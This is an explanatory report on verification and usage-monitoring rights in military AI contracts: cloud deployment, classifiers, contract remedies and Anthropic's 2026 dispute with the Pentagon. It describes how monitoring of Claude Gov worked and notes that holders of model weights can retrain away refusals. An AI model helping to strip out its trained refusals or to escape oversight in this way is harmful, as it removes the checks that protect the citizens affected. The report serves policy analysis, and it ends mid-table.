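# Verification and usage-monitoring rights in government contracts for military AI

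## What it takes to enforce a limit on military use of AI

Armed forces buy much of their artificial intelligence from private companies. Their newest purchases are general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, write software and sort through documents and images. In 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since that September) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four suppliers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* gives those figures. A supplier here is a company that develops a model and sells or licenses its use.

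Suppliers often limit how customers may use their products. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns public-sector customers that the companies whose models it hosts may restrict surveillance, facial recognition or predictive policing, and that some of these limits are absolute while others allow exceptions on request. Such a limit, when written into a contract, is called a use restriction. The Pentagon has recently pushed for fewer of them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that its AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days, so that the government could use a model for anything the law permits. A public dispute with Anthropic followed within weeks. It was mostly about who sets the limits, and much less about who could tell whether soldiers and analysts were following them.

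In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026) calls the American approach "regulation by contract". More and more of the rules on military AI come from agreements between the government and individual companies, and these agreements bind only the parties that signed them. She argues that enforcement in practice depends on the technical controls the supplier can still operate once its model is inside a government system.

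### Rule, information, remedy

To enforce a limit, a supplier needs a rule, information about what users do, and a remedy, meaning a step it can take to stop or penalize a use that breaches the rule. The supplier can't detect breaches without information, or act on them without a remedy.

Tillipman, in the Washington Technology article, separates the scope of a restriction from its enforceability. A contract term that only repeats existing law restricts nothing new, but it can still give the company a remedy. A software company generally cannot go to court over somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights (the US constitutional protection against unreasonable searches), but if its own contract contains the same prohibition, it can claim a breach of that contract. The term does not give the company a say in what the law means, because the government interprets the law first and, during an operation,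 often alone.

Suppliers and governments have used three main arrangements, sometimes in combination. A *verification right* entitles the supplier to evidence of how the model is used, such as logs, audit reports or the results of usage monitoring (collecting or automatically screening users' requests and the model's answers). A *trust-based term* is a use restriction that the supplier has no right or means to check. Under *withheld weights*, the supplier gives access to a running model but keeps custody of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without going through the supplier.

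| Arrangement | Rule | Information | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification right | Needs a use restriction to check against | Yes, as far as the evidence reaches | None by itself; the contract has to add one |
| Trust-based term | Yes | Only what the government volunteers or outsiders discover | A legal claim, which the supplier may never learn it has |
| Withheld weights | None by itself | Only if prompts or alerts travel back to the supplier | The supplier can block requests or cut off access, though the contract may forbid it |

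A company with custody of a model's weights often doesn't know how people use the model, because of where the model runs.

### Where the model runs, and who sees the prompts

Suppose a contract forbids using the model to track named citizens, and an analyst in a military agency breaks the rule. Every day for several weeks, the analyst pastes in phone-location records and asks for the matching street addresses. In separate sessions, the analyst asks who else visits those addresses, and finally has the model write up one person's weekly routine.

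The supplier can monitor use best when the model runs in its own data centres. There, it can screen prompts with a classifier (a program that labels a request or an answer as allowed or suspect, and may block it), and its staff can read the logs if any are kept. A single request to turn coordinates into an address looks innocent, but forty such requests about the same person are suspicious, and a system can detect that pattern only if it keeps a record of earlier requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model because detection works by correlating activity "across time and accounts". Even a full log leaves gaps. A phone number does not reveal its owner's citizenship, and if the rule makes an exception for court orders, the order will probably not be in the prompt.

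Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on those terms, so suppliers looked for a compromise. OpenAI began testing a system that sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts, which can stay on machines the customer controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's version leaves the supplier with less information. The logs sit in the customer's own cloud storage, the alert goes to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This is a sensible design for a bank worried about a rogue employee. In the analyst's case, the alert would go to the analyst's own agency, which works well if the analyst was acting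 alone but is useless if the agency ordered the tracking.

A customer may instead reach the model through another company's cloud. On Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models from several suppliers, the supplier hands its model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that the supplier cannot enter. AWS's *Data protection* states that suppliers therefore cannot see the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. The customer doesn't get the weights, but the supplier isn't running the model either, and it would presumably need AWS's help to shut the analyst out. AWS also does the screening. The April 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated classifiers that look for breaches of AWS's policy or the supplier's. AWS might ask a suspect customer for an explanation and suspend one that gave none. The supplier might receive anonymised metrics, from which it could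 perhaps learn that flags of some kind had become more frequent, but nothing about an analyst or a citizen.

Suppliers have some power to change this, because they set the conditions on which a cloud may offer their models. When Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) found no other setting. AWS's *Data retention* now lists the sharing mode as a legacy setting with no effect. AWS stores the traffic for up to 30 days and may review it, because Anthropic requires human review, but the content does not go to Anthropic. An AWS reviewer could therefore still read the analyst's whole series of requests, but AWS has its own business with the agency to protect.

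Cloud companies run separate regions for classified work. The AWS Secret cloud takes data classified up to Secret. AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and describes it as air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet became available in the Top Secret cloud, AWS told government customers that Bedrock does not retain their content and queries or share them with any model supplier. On those terms, Anthropic has no record of an analyst's use to review, and the only record may be whatever logging the agency has switched on. A supplier can negotiate for more oversight. OpenAI says its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon keeps its own classifiers and security-cleared staff involved.

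The air gap makes enforcement even harder when the military also runs the computers. A copy of the model then sits in a government data centre, where the supplier cannot shut it off remotely. If the supplier's classifiers came with the model, they are not updated between deliveries, and their alerts go to whoever administers the network. The supplier learns that an analyst has broken the limit if the government reports it, or if one of the supplier's own cleared employees notices and may lawfully say so.

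When a model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone or a laptop (edge deployment), even the administrator may see nothing, because the device can work for long periods without a connection. An analyst with a capable model on a laptop could build the whole file without anyone else receiving a record of it. The only remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and people who hold the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The contract determines whether the government has the right to do so.

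### How the government buys, and what a supplier can do about a breach

If the supplier learns of a breach from a log, an alert or a newspaper, its options depend on how the government bought the model.

According to Washington Technology, federal agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rulebook for federal purchasing. The contract starts from the supplier's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, and the government must negotiate for broader rights. An agency that orders from a master contract negotiated at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, largely accepts those terms as they are. Part 15 of the regulation allows the two sides to negotiate tailored terms, but the process is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

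A commercial supplier gets its limit on use into the contract almost by default, but its remedies for a breach are restricted. GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018) is a standard clause that overrides parts of a supplier's terms when the user is a federal agency. A supplier that believes the agency is in breach may not suspend or revoke the agency's rights unilaterally, except as the contract allows. It has to pursue its claim "while continuing performance". The clause preserves audit rights but treats them mainly as a way to correct billing. The supplier pays for the audit, any discrepancy may lead to a charge, and the agency doesn't have to pay a disputed charge until the dispute ends. This suits a supplier looking for unlicensed copies, but not one that discovers a prohibited use with nothing to bill for, such as keeping a file on a private citizen.

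The duty to keep working during a dispute comes from the Contract Disputes Act, which governs disputes over federal procurement contracts. The Act lets agencies demand continued performance, and the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is finally resolved and to comply in the meantime with the decisions of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* considers how this would have affected Google on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to identify objects in drone footage that more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel. The contract is not public, but if the usual defence rules applied, stopping work over an alleged breach would probably have put Google itself in material breach, and the stoppage would have entered the performance record that agencies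 consult before they award new contracts.

The government has a reasonable motive for this. It needs the contractor to keep supporting the mission while the two sides resolve their differences (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). However, the basic clause covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which the magazine takes to mean disputes that another clause could resolve, such as one on changes or terminations. A complaint that the government used a model in a forbidden way may not fit that description. But Department of Defense rules also provide for continued performance in related disputes, for example when the contracting officer decides that continued performance is vital to national security. A contracting officer seems very likely to decide that about a model in daily use for intelligence work.

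A supplier that takes the government to court for breaking a usage limit can mainly win money. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Tucker Act gives that consent for certain claims for money damages and sends them to the Court of Federal Claims (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025). The court can also declare the parties' rights under the Contract Disputes Act, as it held in a case about a post office lease in Brooklyn, which PubK's *COFC Relief in a CDA Case Is Not Limited To Monetary Damages* reports. A supplier might therefore win a declaration that its contract forbids tracking named citizens. That could help prevent later violations, but it would not order the government to stop a current one.

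The closest precedent for usage monitoring involves a program for viewing naval bases in 3D, which the software firm Bitmanagement licensed to the US Navy through a reseller. From 2012 the Navy could install unlimited copies, but only 20 people could use the program at once, and the Navy agreed to run a tracking application called Flexera to enforce that cap. The Navy then made the program available on more than 429,000 computers, and Flexera failed to work as intended. Bitmanagement sued for copyright infringement in 2016 and lost at trial. An appeals court revived the case in 2021, ruling that the tracking was a condition of the Navy's licence (Justia, *Bitmanagement Software GMBH v. United States*, 2021). In January 2025 the same court upheld an award of $154,400, although the firm had asked for $85.9 million.

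The case partly helps a supplier of AI. Because the Navy had failed to keep its promise to monitor use, its copying became infringement, and the Navy had to prove how much it had really used the program. But compensation depends on the owner's loss, as Circuit Judge Stark (2025) explained in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, and the court measured that loss by the licence the two sides would have agreed on in a negotiation. By that measure the analyst owes the supplier very little, perhaps a few dollars of computing that the agency has already paid for. Damages for breach of contract would be calculated differently, but they would also depend on the supplier's loss, when it was the citizen who was harmed.

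The $200 million awards of 2025 instead used other transaction agreements, which are defence contracts made outside the standard purchasing rules. A Pentagon memorandum of March 2025 made these the default for buying under its software acquisition pathway, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to them. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) says there is "no statutory process" for resolving disagreements under these agreements and advises officials to consider including one. The parties negotiate their own termination rights, notice periods and remedies.

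This gives a supplier with leverage an opening that the commercial route lacks. No standard clause obliges it to keep performing unless the agreement contains one, so it could ask for a right to suspend service on evidence of a breach. A supplier that doesn't ask, or is refused, has no default rules to fall back on. The guide is written for government negotiators, so its passage on remedies after a termination covers what the company may owe the government, and its passage on audits covers the company's accounts. It also notes that if the government follows a successful prototype with an ordinary procurement contract, the Contract Disputes Act applies to that contract. A supplier that had won a right to suspend would then have to negotiate it again.

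When an agreement does not cover disputes, a supplier can still try the Court of Federal Claims. Morrison Foerster (2017) reported that the court had that year held for the first time that damages were available for breach of an other transaction. The suit was filed in 2016 by a company called Spectre, which sought $47 million from the government over an agreement with NASA on pressure sensors. The court rejected the claim in August 2025, nine years after Spectre filed, in a decision that Morrison Foerster (2025) likened to any other contract dispute. Spectre appealed but received nothing, and an agreed order, the Federal Circuit's *Spectre Corp. v. United States* (2025), ended the appeal that December.

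A model can also reach the military inside another company's product. Claude, for instance, runs on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Palantir is an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into its own system. Tillipman points out that the relevant rights may then be spread across several contracts, and that a private agreement between integrator and supplier may govern how the model is used in the field. The supplier in the example would have to complain about the analyst to the integrator, its own customer, and hope that the integrator would raise the matter with the agency, a customer the integrator will want to keep. Bitmanagement was in a similar position. It had sold through a reseller, no express licence covered the Navy's use, and the courts had to infer one from years of dealings.

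The supplier's remaining option is to terminate the contract. Tillipman objects that this withdraws the technology from everyone, including thousands of blameless users, and does nothing about a forbidden use that has already happened. The supplier may also be unable to cancel. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would invoke "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The government, by contrast, can usually end a contract at its own convenience, and a contractor that suspects bad faith has to sue afterwards. PubK reports that by April 2026, hundreds of contractors that the US foreign aid agency dropped in 2025 had got no further than surviving a motion to dismiss.

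Of the supplier's tools, only a block that acts before the model answers would have prevented the file from being created. Tillipman thinks such technical enforcement may achieve what contract terms cannot, but she also recognizes that a supplier's classifier could stop a lawful request under a contract that promises any lawful use. The contract language that OpenAI had published by March 2026 did not settle whether the classifier or the promise would take precedence.

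## Anthropic's 2025 contract: what the supplier could see on classified networks

Anthropic put its Claude models on the US government's classified networks before any other leading AI company did. Its terms for the military always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. Most of what outsiders know about whether Anthropic could check that the military kept to those limits comes from the lawsuits of 2026. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. Anthropic replied that it could neither interfere with the model nor see what the military was doing with it.

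### Two routes into the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling, according to Anthropic's announcement that month. It was an other transaction agreement, a type whose terms the two sides mostly negotiate themselves. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The pages concern this agreement and the three parallel ones with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and many are heavily redacted. The readable parts require the companies to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", forecast the risks of their own models, and join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises.

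The agreements also let the companies receive sensitive information, including briefings on military missions and threats. Anthropic could have learned a lot this way about what the Pentagon wanted from AI. But officials would have chosen what went into a briefing, and a briefing is not a record of what users asked the model. The Intercept reported no term that let Anthropic inspect the military's use of Claude.

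Much of that use came through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, on these platforms since March 2025, four months before the award, according to the undisputed facts set out by Judge Rita Lin in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The best-known partner was Palantir, the integrator behind the Maven Smart System. By February 2026 Claude was so deeply embedded in defence work through contractors like Palantir that removing it could take months, according to Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026).

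The limits on use also applied through Anthropic's partners, who had agreed to the usage policy that contained them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, called them terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". Even if Anthropic had obtained a right to see logs in the July agreement, that right might not have covered an analyst who used Claude through Palantir.

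Accounts differ on how far the July agreement extended to classified networks. In *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz understood it to cover them, with Palantir as an additional channel. The Intercept places the falling-out at a later amendment that would have allowed classified deployment. The court's dates fit best if the classified use went through partners and the July money paid for prototypes. The partners' contracts would settle the question, but they have not been made public.

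### Claude Gov and its safeguards

The commercial version of Claude may refuse to work with classified documents, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model it was using refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly, but Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even negligent. The agency was using a general-purpose model for specialist work, and nobody at Anthropic had decided to block it.

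The court order describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude and what remained of them on Claude Gov.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model towards its values, including refusals | Also trained, but better suited to classified material |
| Automatic monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts; cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores |
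| Usage policy | The standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but always including the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

By January 2026 the military version of the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Judge Lin called it "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

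Claude Gov had a monitoring program that did roughly what a supplier would want, scoring prompts for risk as they came in, but the supplier could not access the results. If the program scored prompts one at a time, it might have rated all forty of the analyst's requests in the earlier example as low risk. High scores would have been useful only if someone on the government's side read them and wanted to act, and the order does not identify any such person.

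### The "no kill switch" filing

In March 2026, after talks over the two bans broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut its products out of defence contracts. The Pentagon argued in part that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded in a court declaration on 20 March that the company had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log into a military system to change a running model. He added that Anthropic could not see the prompts and could supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved them, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a reprint of a WIRED article.

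A month later the company made the same case to a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, quotes staff declarations on what happens to a model after delivery. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. The government tests it and, if it is approved, it runs inside a secure government system. From that point Anthropic "does not have any ongoing access to models" and cannot operate or read any classifier or other monitoring system attached to them. The running model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement and send it through the same testing. The company could therefore influence the military's use of Claude only before deployment, mainly through training.

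Anthropic had a strong motive to say it could see and do nothing on these networks, since that would make sabotage seem unlikely. But the Pentagon controlled the systems and had an equally strong motive to prove the company wrong. Michael filed a declaration listing ways in which Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. By August, however, the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access, and Judge Lin described Anthropic's evidence on the point as unrebutted. The company's account is probably true, at least on remote control.

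Anthropic could see so little partly because it had no arrangement for its staff to read the logs and act on what they found. Secrecy alone does not explain its limited view. After an 18-month vetting process, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had cleared the company to support classified projects up to Top Secret, and Anthropic had people who could lawfully have read the logs.

### Refusals, classifiers and engineers on site

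Seven weeks before the April brief, thezvi had published an account that gave the supplier a more active role. According to that post, which drew on public and private sources, Claude Gov came with a full safety stack: trained refusals, external classifiers that could reject a request or flag it for later analysis, and Anthropic engineers who worked alongside the military and "were able to monitor queries". But thezvi did not know whether the contract guaranteed any of this or the Pentagon merely allowed it.

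The refusals are consistent with the filing, because Anthropic trained them into the model before delivery and they kept working without anybody at the company watching. A senior administration official may have been referring to them in February, when the official complained to Axios that Claude might unexpectedly block some applications. The refusals do little for verification, though, because only the user sees them, not the company.

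The accounts of the classifiers are harder to reconcile. According to the court order, Claude Gov's monitor could not intervene. That seems consistent with flagging prompts for later analysis, as long as the government does the analysis, but not with rejecting requests. Perhaps thezvi's sources were describing commercial Claude's safeguards, or a design that Anthropic had offered and the Pentagon had not adopted. Different platforms may also have run different software. The brief limits its claims to "existing arrangements" and to models deployed through a partner platform, so an earlier or separate deployment could have had stronger controls.

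Both accounts of the engineers may be true, but of different people. An engineer with a security clearance who helped a military unit with its system could easily see what the unit typed. Anthropic told the court that any cleared engineer with access to a deployed model would get that access solely from the Pentagon and work under its oversight. Secrecy rules would presumably stop the engineer from reporting a classified query to colleagues without clearance, including most of the company's management. An employee might therefore have seen a great deal without the company learning anything it could use to enforce a contract. This would be consistent with the brief's wording, which denies "direct visibility" into how the military used the model.

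This last reading seems the most likely, but it depends on how many engineers there were, whether they could read the queries of users they were not helping, and what they were supposed to do if they saw a forbidden use. Neither side has made these facts public. Cleared engineers would have given Anthropic a modest verification right if they had a duty to report breaches to a cleared lawyer at the company, but not if they were there only to fix bugs, however many queries they saw.

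### The Venezuela raid

In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid in which people were shot. The military used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The same administration official who complained about blocked applications told Axios that an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive, in a way that implied disapproval, whether Claude had been used.

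Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with any industry partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) gives a slightly different version, taken from The Hill, in which the Anthropic executive asked how Claude had been used. The Palantir executive took the question as criticism and passed it on to the Pentagon.

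The court papers do not name the operation, but they appear to describe the same exchange, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a company that supplies the military with operational software. Michael told the court that the executive had questioned the propriety of using Claude. Judge Lin found no evidence of whether the concern was moral, legal or about Claude's ability to do the job, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Both sides accept that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Gioino's article also reported that Anthropic banned "kinetic" uses of Claude, which would have made it doubtful that the raid was a permitted use, but Michael's own memorandum called the questioned use "clearly permitted". The evidence fits either a routine technical question that a nervous contractor misheard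 or a pointed question that Anthropic later played down.

The official's version supports Anthropic's account that it could not see how Claude was used. An executive with access to the logs, or to a report from an engineer who had read them, would not have needed to ask Palantir whether Claude had taken part in the raid. Anthropic had to rely on Palantir, its integrator, whose most important customer was the government, and Palantir reported the question to the government.

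Asking the question also hurt Anthropic. Michael's memorandum, the main justification for the supply-chain designation, lists it among the reasons Anthropic had become a threat and describes it as the final step in the company's growing hostility. A contractual right to a monthly usage report lets a supplier check how its product is used without making an inquiry that looks like an accusation. Other suppliers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic, and without such a right they may well decide not to ask.

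In the same statement to Axios, Anthropic's spokesperson said government agencies were using Claude "in line with our Usage Policy". Ten weeks later, the company told a court it had no direct view of that use. The February assurance may have been correct, but Anthropic can only have based it on what the Pentagon and the partners had said, or on not having heard of any violations.

### The school in Minab

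On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American airstrike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The military still had Claude, because the ban on Anthropic that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the day before allowed up to six months to phase the model out. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification".

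None of this establishes that Claude had anything to do with the school. Claude was not the only model in use during the campaign, in which American forces struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Gadget Review's *Pentagon Declares Grok AI Helped Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran*, citing The Hill, reports both that figure and a Pentagon official's sworn declaration that xAI's Grok was part of the targeting systems. An outsider cannot determine which software was used for a single strike in a campaign of that size.

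Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know whether Claude had been used in the Minab strike. He added that if it had been, the use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

The second statement follows from how Anthropic wrote the limit, which banned lethal autonomous warfare but not helping a human officer choose targets, even if the officer chooses terribly. In Scientific American, a critic named Asaro illustrates this gap with Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly generate long lists of targets for a human to approve. He argues that such systems automate targeting even though they fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons. The magazine raises the possibility that Claude was doing something similar inside Palantir's software, and that no one at Anthropic could say where analysis ended and targeting began.

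So Amodei could rule out a breach only by assuming that a person had really made the decision to strike. That is reasonable given how the American military is supposed to work, but Anthropic had no way to check whether it was true on a particular day. If an officer had approved several hundred suggested targets in an afternoon, with a few seconds for each, it would have been debatable whether a human was still in control in the sense that Anthropic intended. The company would not have known that the question had come up.

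Access to the prompts would have helped only partly. A log could have shown whether Claude ever received coordinates or images of the school, which would have answered Bloomberg's first question. It would not have shown how long the officer looked at Claude's answer, what other intelligence the officer had, or whether anybody objected. The evidence for human control is mostly in the military's own records of how it approved the strike. The surveillance ban is easier to monitor from prompts, because much of the forbidden activity consists of what users ask the model to do.

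### A limit that depends on the customer

Anthropic's two bans were trust-based terms, even though Claude Gov had a monitor and the company had staff with clearances. Such terms can still influence what people do. A military lawyer who reads the policy may advise against a project, and a contractor may decline to build a tool that would violate it. The Pentagon clearly took the bans seriously, since it went to great lengths to get rid of them. Its officials objected to the grey areas and to a company setting any limits on the military. They would have had less reason to fight over the limits if they had expected to ignore them.

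There is little direct evidence, however, that the bans changed anything. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the bans had obstructed an operation. Anthropic cited this in court as evidence that they were harmless, and noted that Hegseth had never claimed to want Claude for either banned purpose. But Amodei also would not have known if the military had quietly dropped a project because of the bans, or if it had violated them. A supplier in this position cannot treat a lack of reported violations as evidence that its customer is complying.

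In September 2026 the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude in Palantir's Maven. If a court or a congressional committee now wanted to know whether anyone had used Claude for mass surveillance during those eighteen months, Anthropic would have no logs of its own, so the court or committee would have to ask the Pentagon and its contractors.

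## The failed renegotiation between Anthropic and the Pentagon

For most of 2025, the Pentagon used Claude under terms that included Anthropic's two bans. That autumn it began asking the company to drop them, and the talks lasted until the end of February 2026. The two sides argued mostly about what the contract would forbid and whose interpretation would prevail. They paid less attention to monitoring, and the only monitoring clause whose wording became public made it the Pentagon's responsibility.

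### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth told commanders in the Department of War's 9 January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that military AI was a race. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model might not reliably do what people intend. He wanted the newest models on military systems within 30 days of their public release.

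Near the end of the order, Hegseth required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman thinks the order can reasonably be read to cover technical limits as well as written ones. On that reading, a supplier that signed an "any lawful use" clause but trained its model to refuse some lawful requests would still be offering a product the department did not want.

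Hegseth also ordered new measurements of how much the military used its AI systems and what they contributed to missions, so that future funding would go to the tools that worked. He did not assign any office to check that the uses were lawful, so that job presumably stayed with the military's existing lawyers and inspectors.

Anthropic's existing terms had to change to comply with this order, because they prohibited some uses even when the law allowed them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said in February that it had signed the 2025 agreements with all four suppliers "without a lot of specificity", Defense One (2026) reported. The Pentagon now wanted the four at "the same baseline", because it planned to let other people build agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps) on its systems. A common baseline could make this easier, since an agent might use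 models from two or three suppliers and its builder would otherwise have to reconcile their usage policies.

The Pentagon had made its demand before the memorandum to which Tillipman traces the conflict. In autumn 2025 it was discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, its platform for giving three million staff access to AI models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that the demand soon widened from GenAI.mil to every current and future deployment. The memorandum turned this bargaining position into an order from the secretary, which presumably left Michael less room to compromise.

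### The offers

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions early but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December, Michael and Amodei traded drafts by email. A court released the emails on 30 June 2026, and *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) published them.

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic offered in December. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to a red line. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* describes what seems to be the same conversation. In the Pentagon's version, Amodei suggested that officials would need Anthropic's permission to intercept incoming missiles. A company spokesman called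 that "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence. Unnamed sources familiar with Anthropic's view told Semafor that the company had offered a specific exemption for it. Both accounts may be partly true. An executive offering to grant exceptions could easily have said "call us" even if the proposed contract exempted missile defence, because that exemption would not cover other unforeseen emergencies.

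In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was hoping for a "revised POV" from Anthropic. On 15 January Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the company's proposed guardrails. He said they reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's conduct of operations. Michael found the guardrails "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also wrote that the Pentagon drew no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which was a problem for the missile exemption because it depended on that distinction.

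By mid-February, the talks had become a dispute about drafting. On February 15, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the opening of the message.

The Pentagon made its concessions in the last week, and Michael described them on the record in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. The department offered to acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its long-standing policies on autonomous weapons. It also invited Anthropic to take part in its AI ethics board. It refused to put in writing a ban on using Claude for mass surveillance or for final targeting decisions without a human because, Michael said, law and policy already barred both.

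Michael also disclosed part of a clause on human oversight, which thezvi quotes. In it, the department would affirm that it would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and "monitor and retain the ability to override or disable the AI system". The words "as appropriate" follow after an omission. According to thezvi, whose account draws partly on unnamed private sources, Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon get around the restrictions. Anthropic said publicly that the new language came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

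Because of the omission, it is unclear whether "as appropriate" qualified the whole promise or only the part about disabling the system. If it qualified only that part, it was harmless, since an officer should disable a system only when there is a reason. If it qualified the whole promise, the Pentagon could decide in a particular case that monitoring the system or keeping an override was not appropriate. thezvi gives a plausible example in which the department removes an override because an enemy might seize it. That could be a sound military decision, but it would leave the promise with no effect.

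Even without the two words, Anthropic would have learned little under the clause. The Pentagon promised to monitor the AI system, which helps catch malfunctions, but the published part does not commit it to review what its staff asked the system to do or to report anything to the supplier.

The last substantive dispute was apparently about data on Americans that the government can buy. Amodei (2026) explained the concern on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Agencies need no warrant to buy data showing where Americans go, what they look at online and whom they know, and a capable model can assemble it into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". If the agency in the earlier example had bought the phone-location records from a data broker, the analyst who used them to trace a citizen's routine might have broken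 no law, in which case an "all lawful uses" contract would have permitted the tracing.

According to thezvi, Anthropic offered late in the talks to let the Pentagon use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law that governs intelligence wiretaps inside the United States, in exchange for not having to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on that analysis. Coinlive summarises a leaked staff memo in which Amodei likewise wrote that the Pentagon had asked near the end to remove a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". Both accounts may come from Anthropic's side, and Michael has disputed much of how the company described the talks. Anthropic's public statements do show that purchased data was central to its objection.

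The two sides may have been close on the remaining wording. On 4 March, five days after the public break, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who would have checked, and who would have decided

| Terms | Who interprets the limits | Who monitors use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy in force in 2025 | The military applies them first; Anthropic can claim a breach | The government and its contractors | Documented in the court's undisputed facts |
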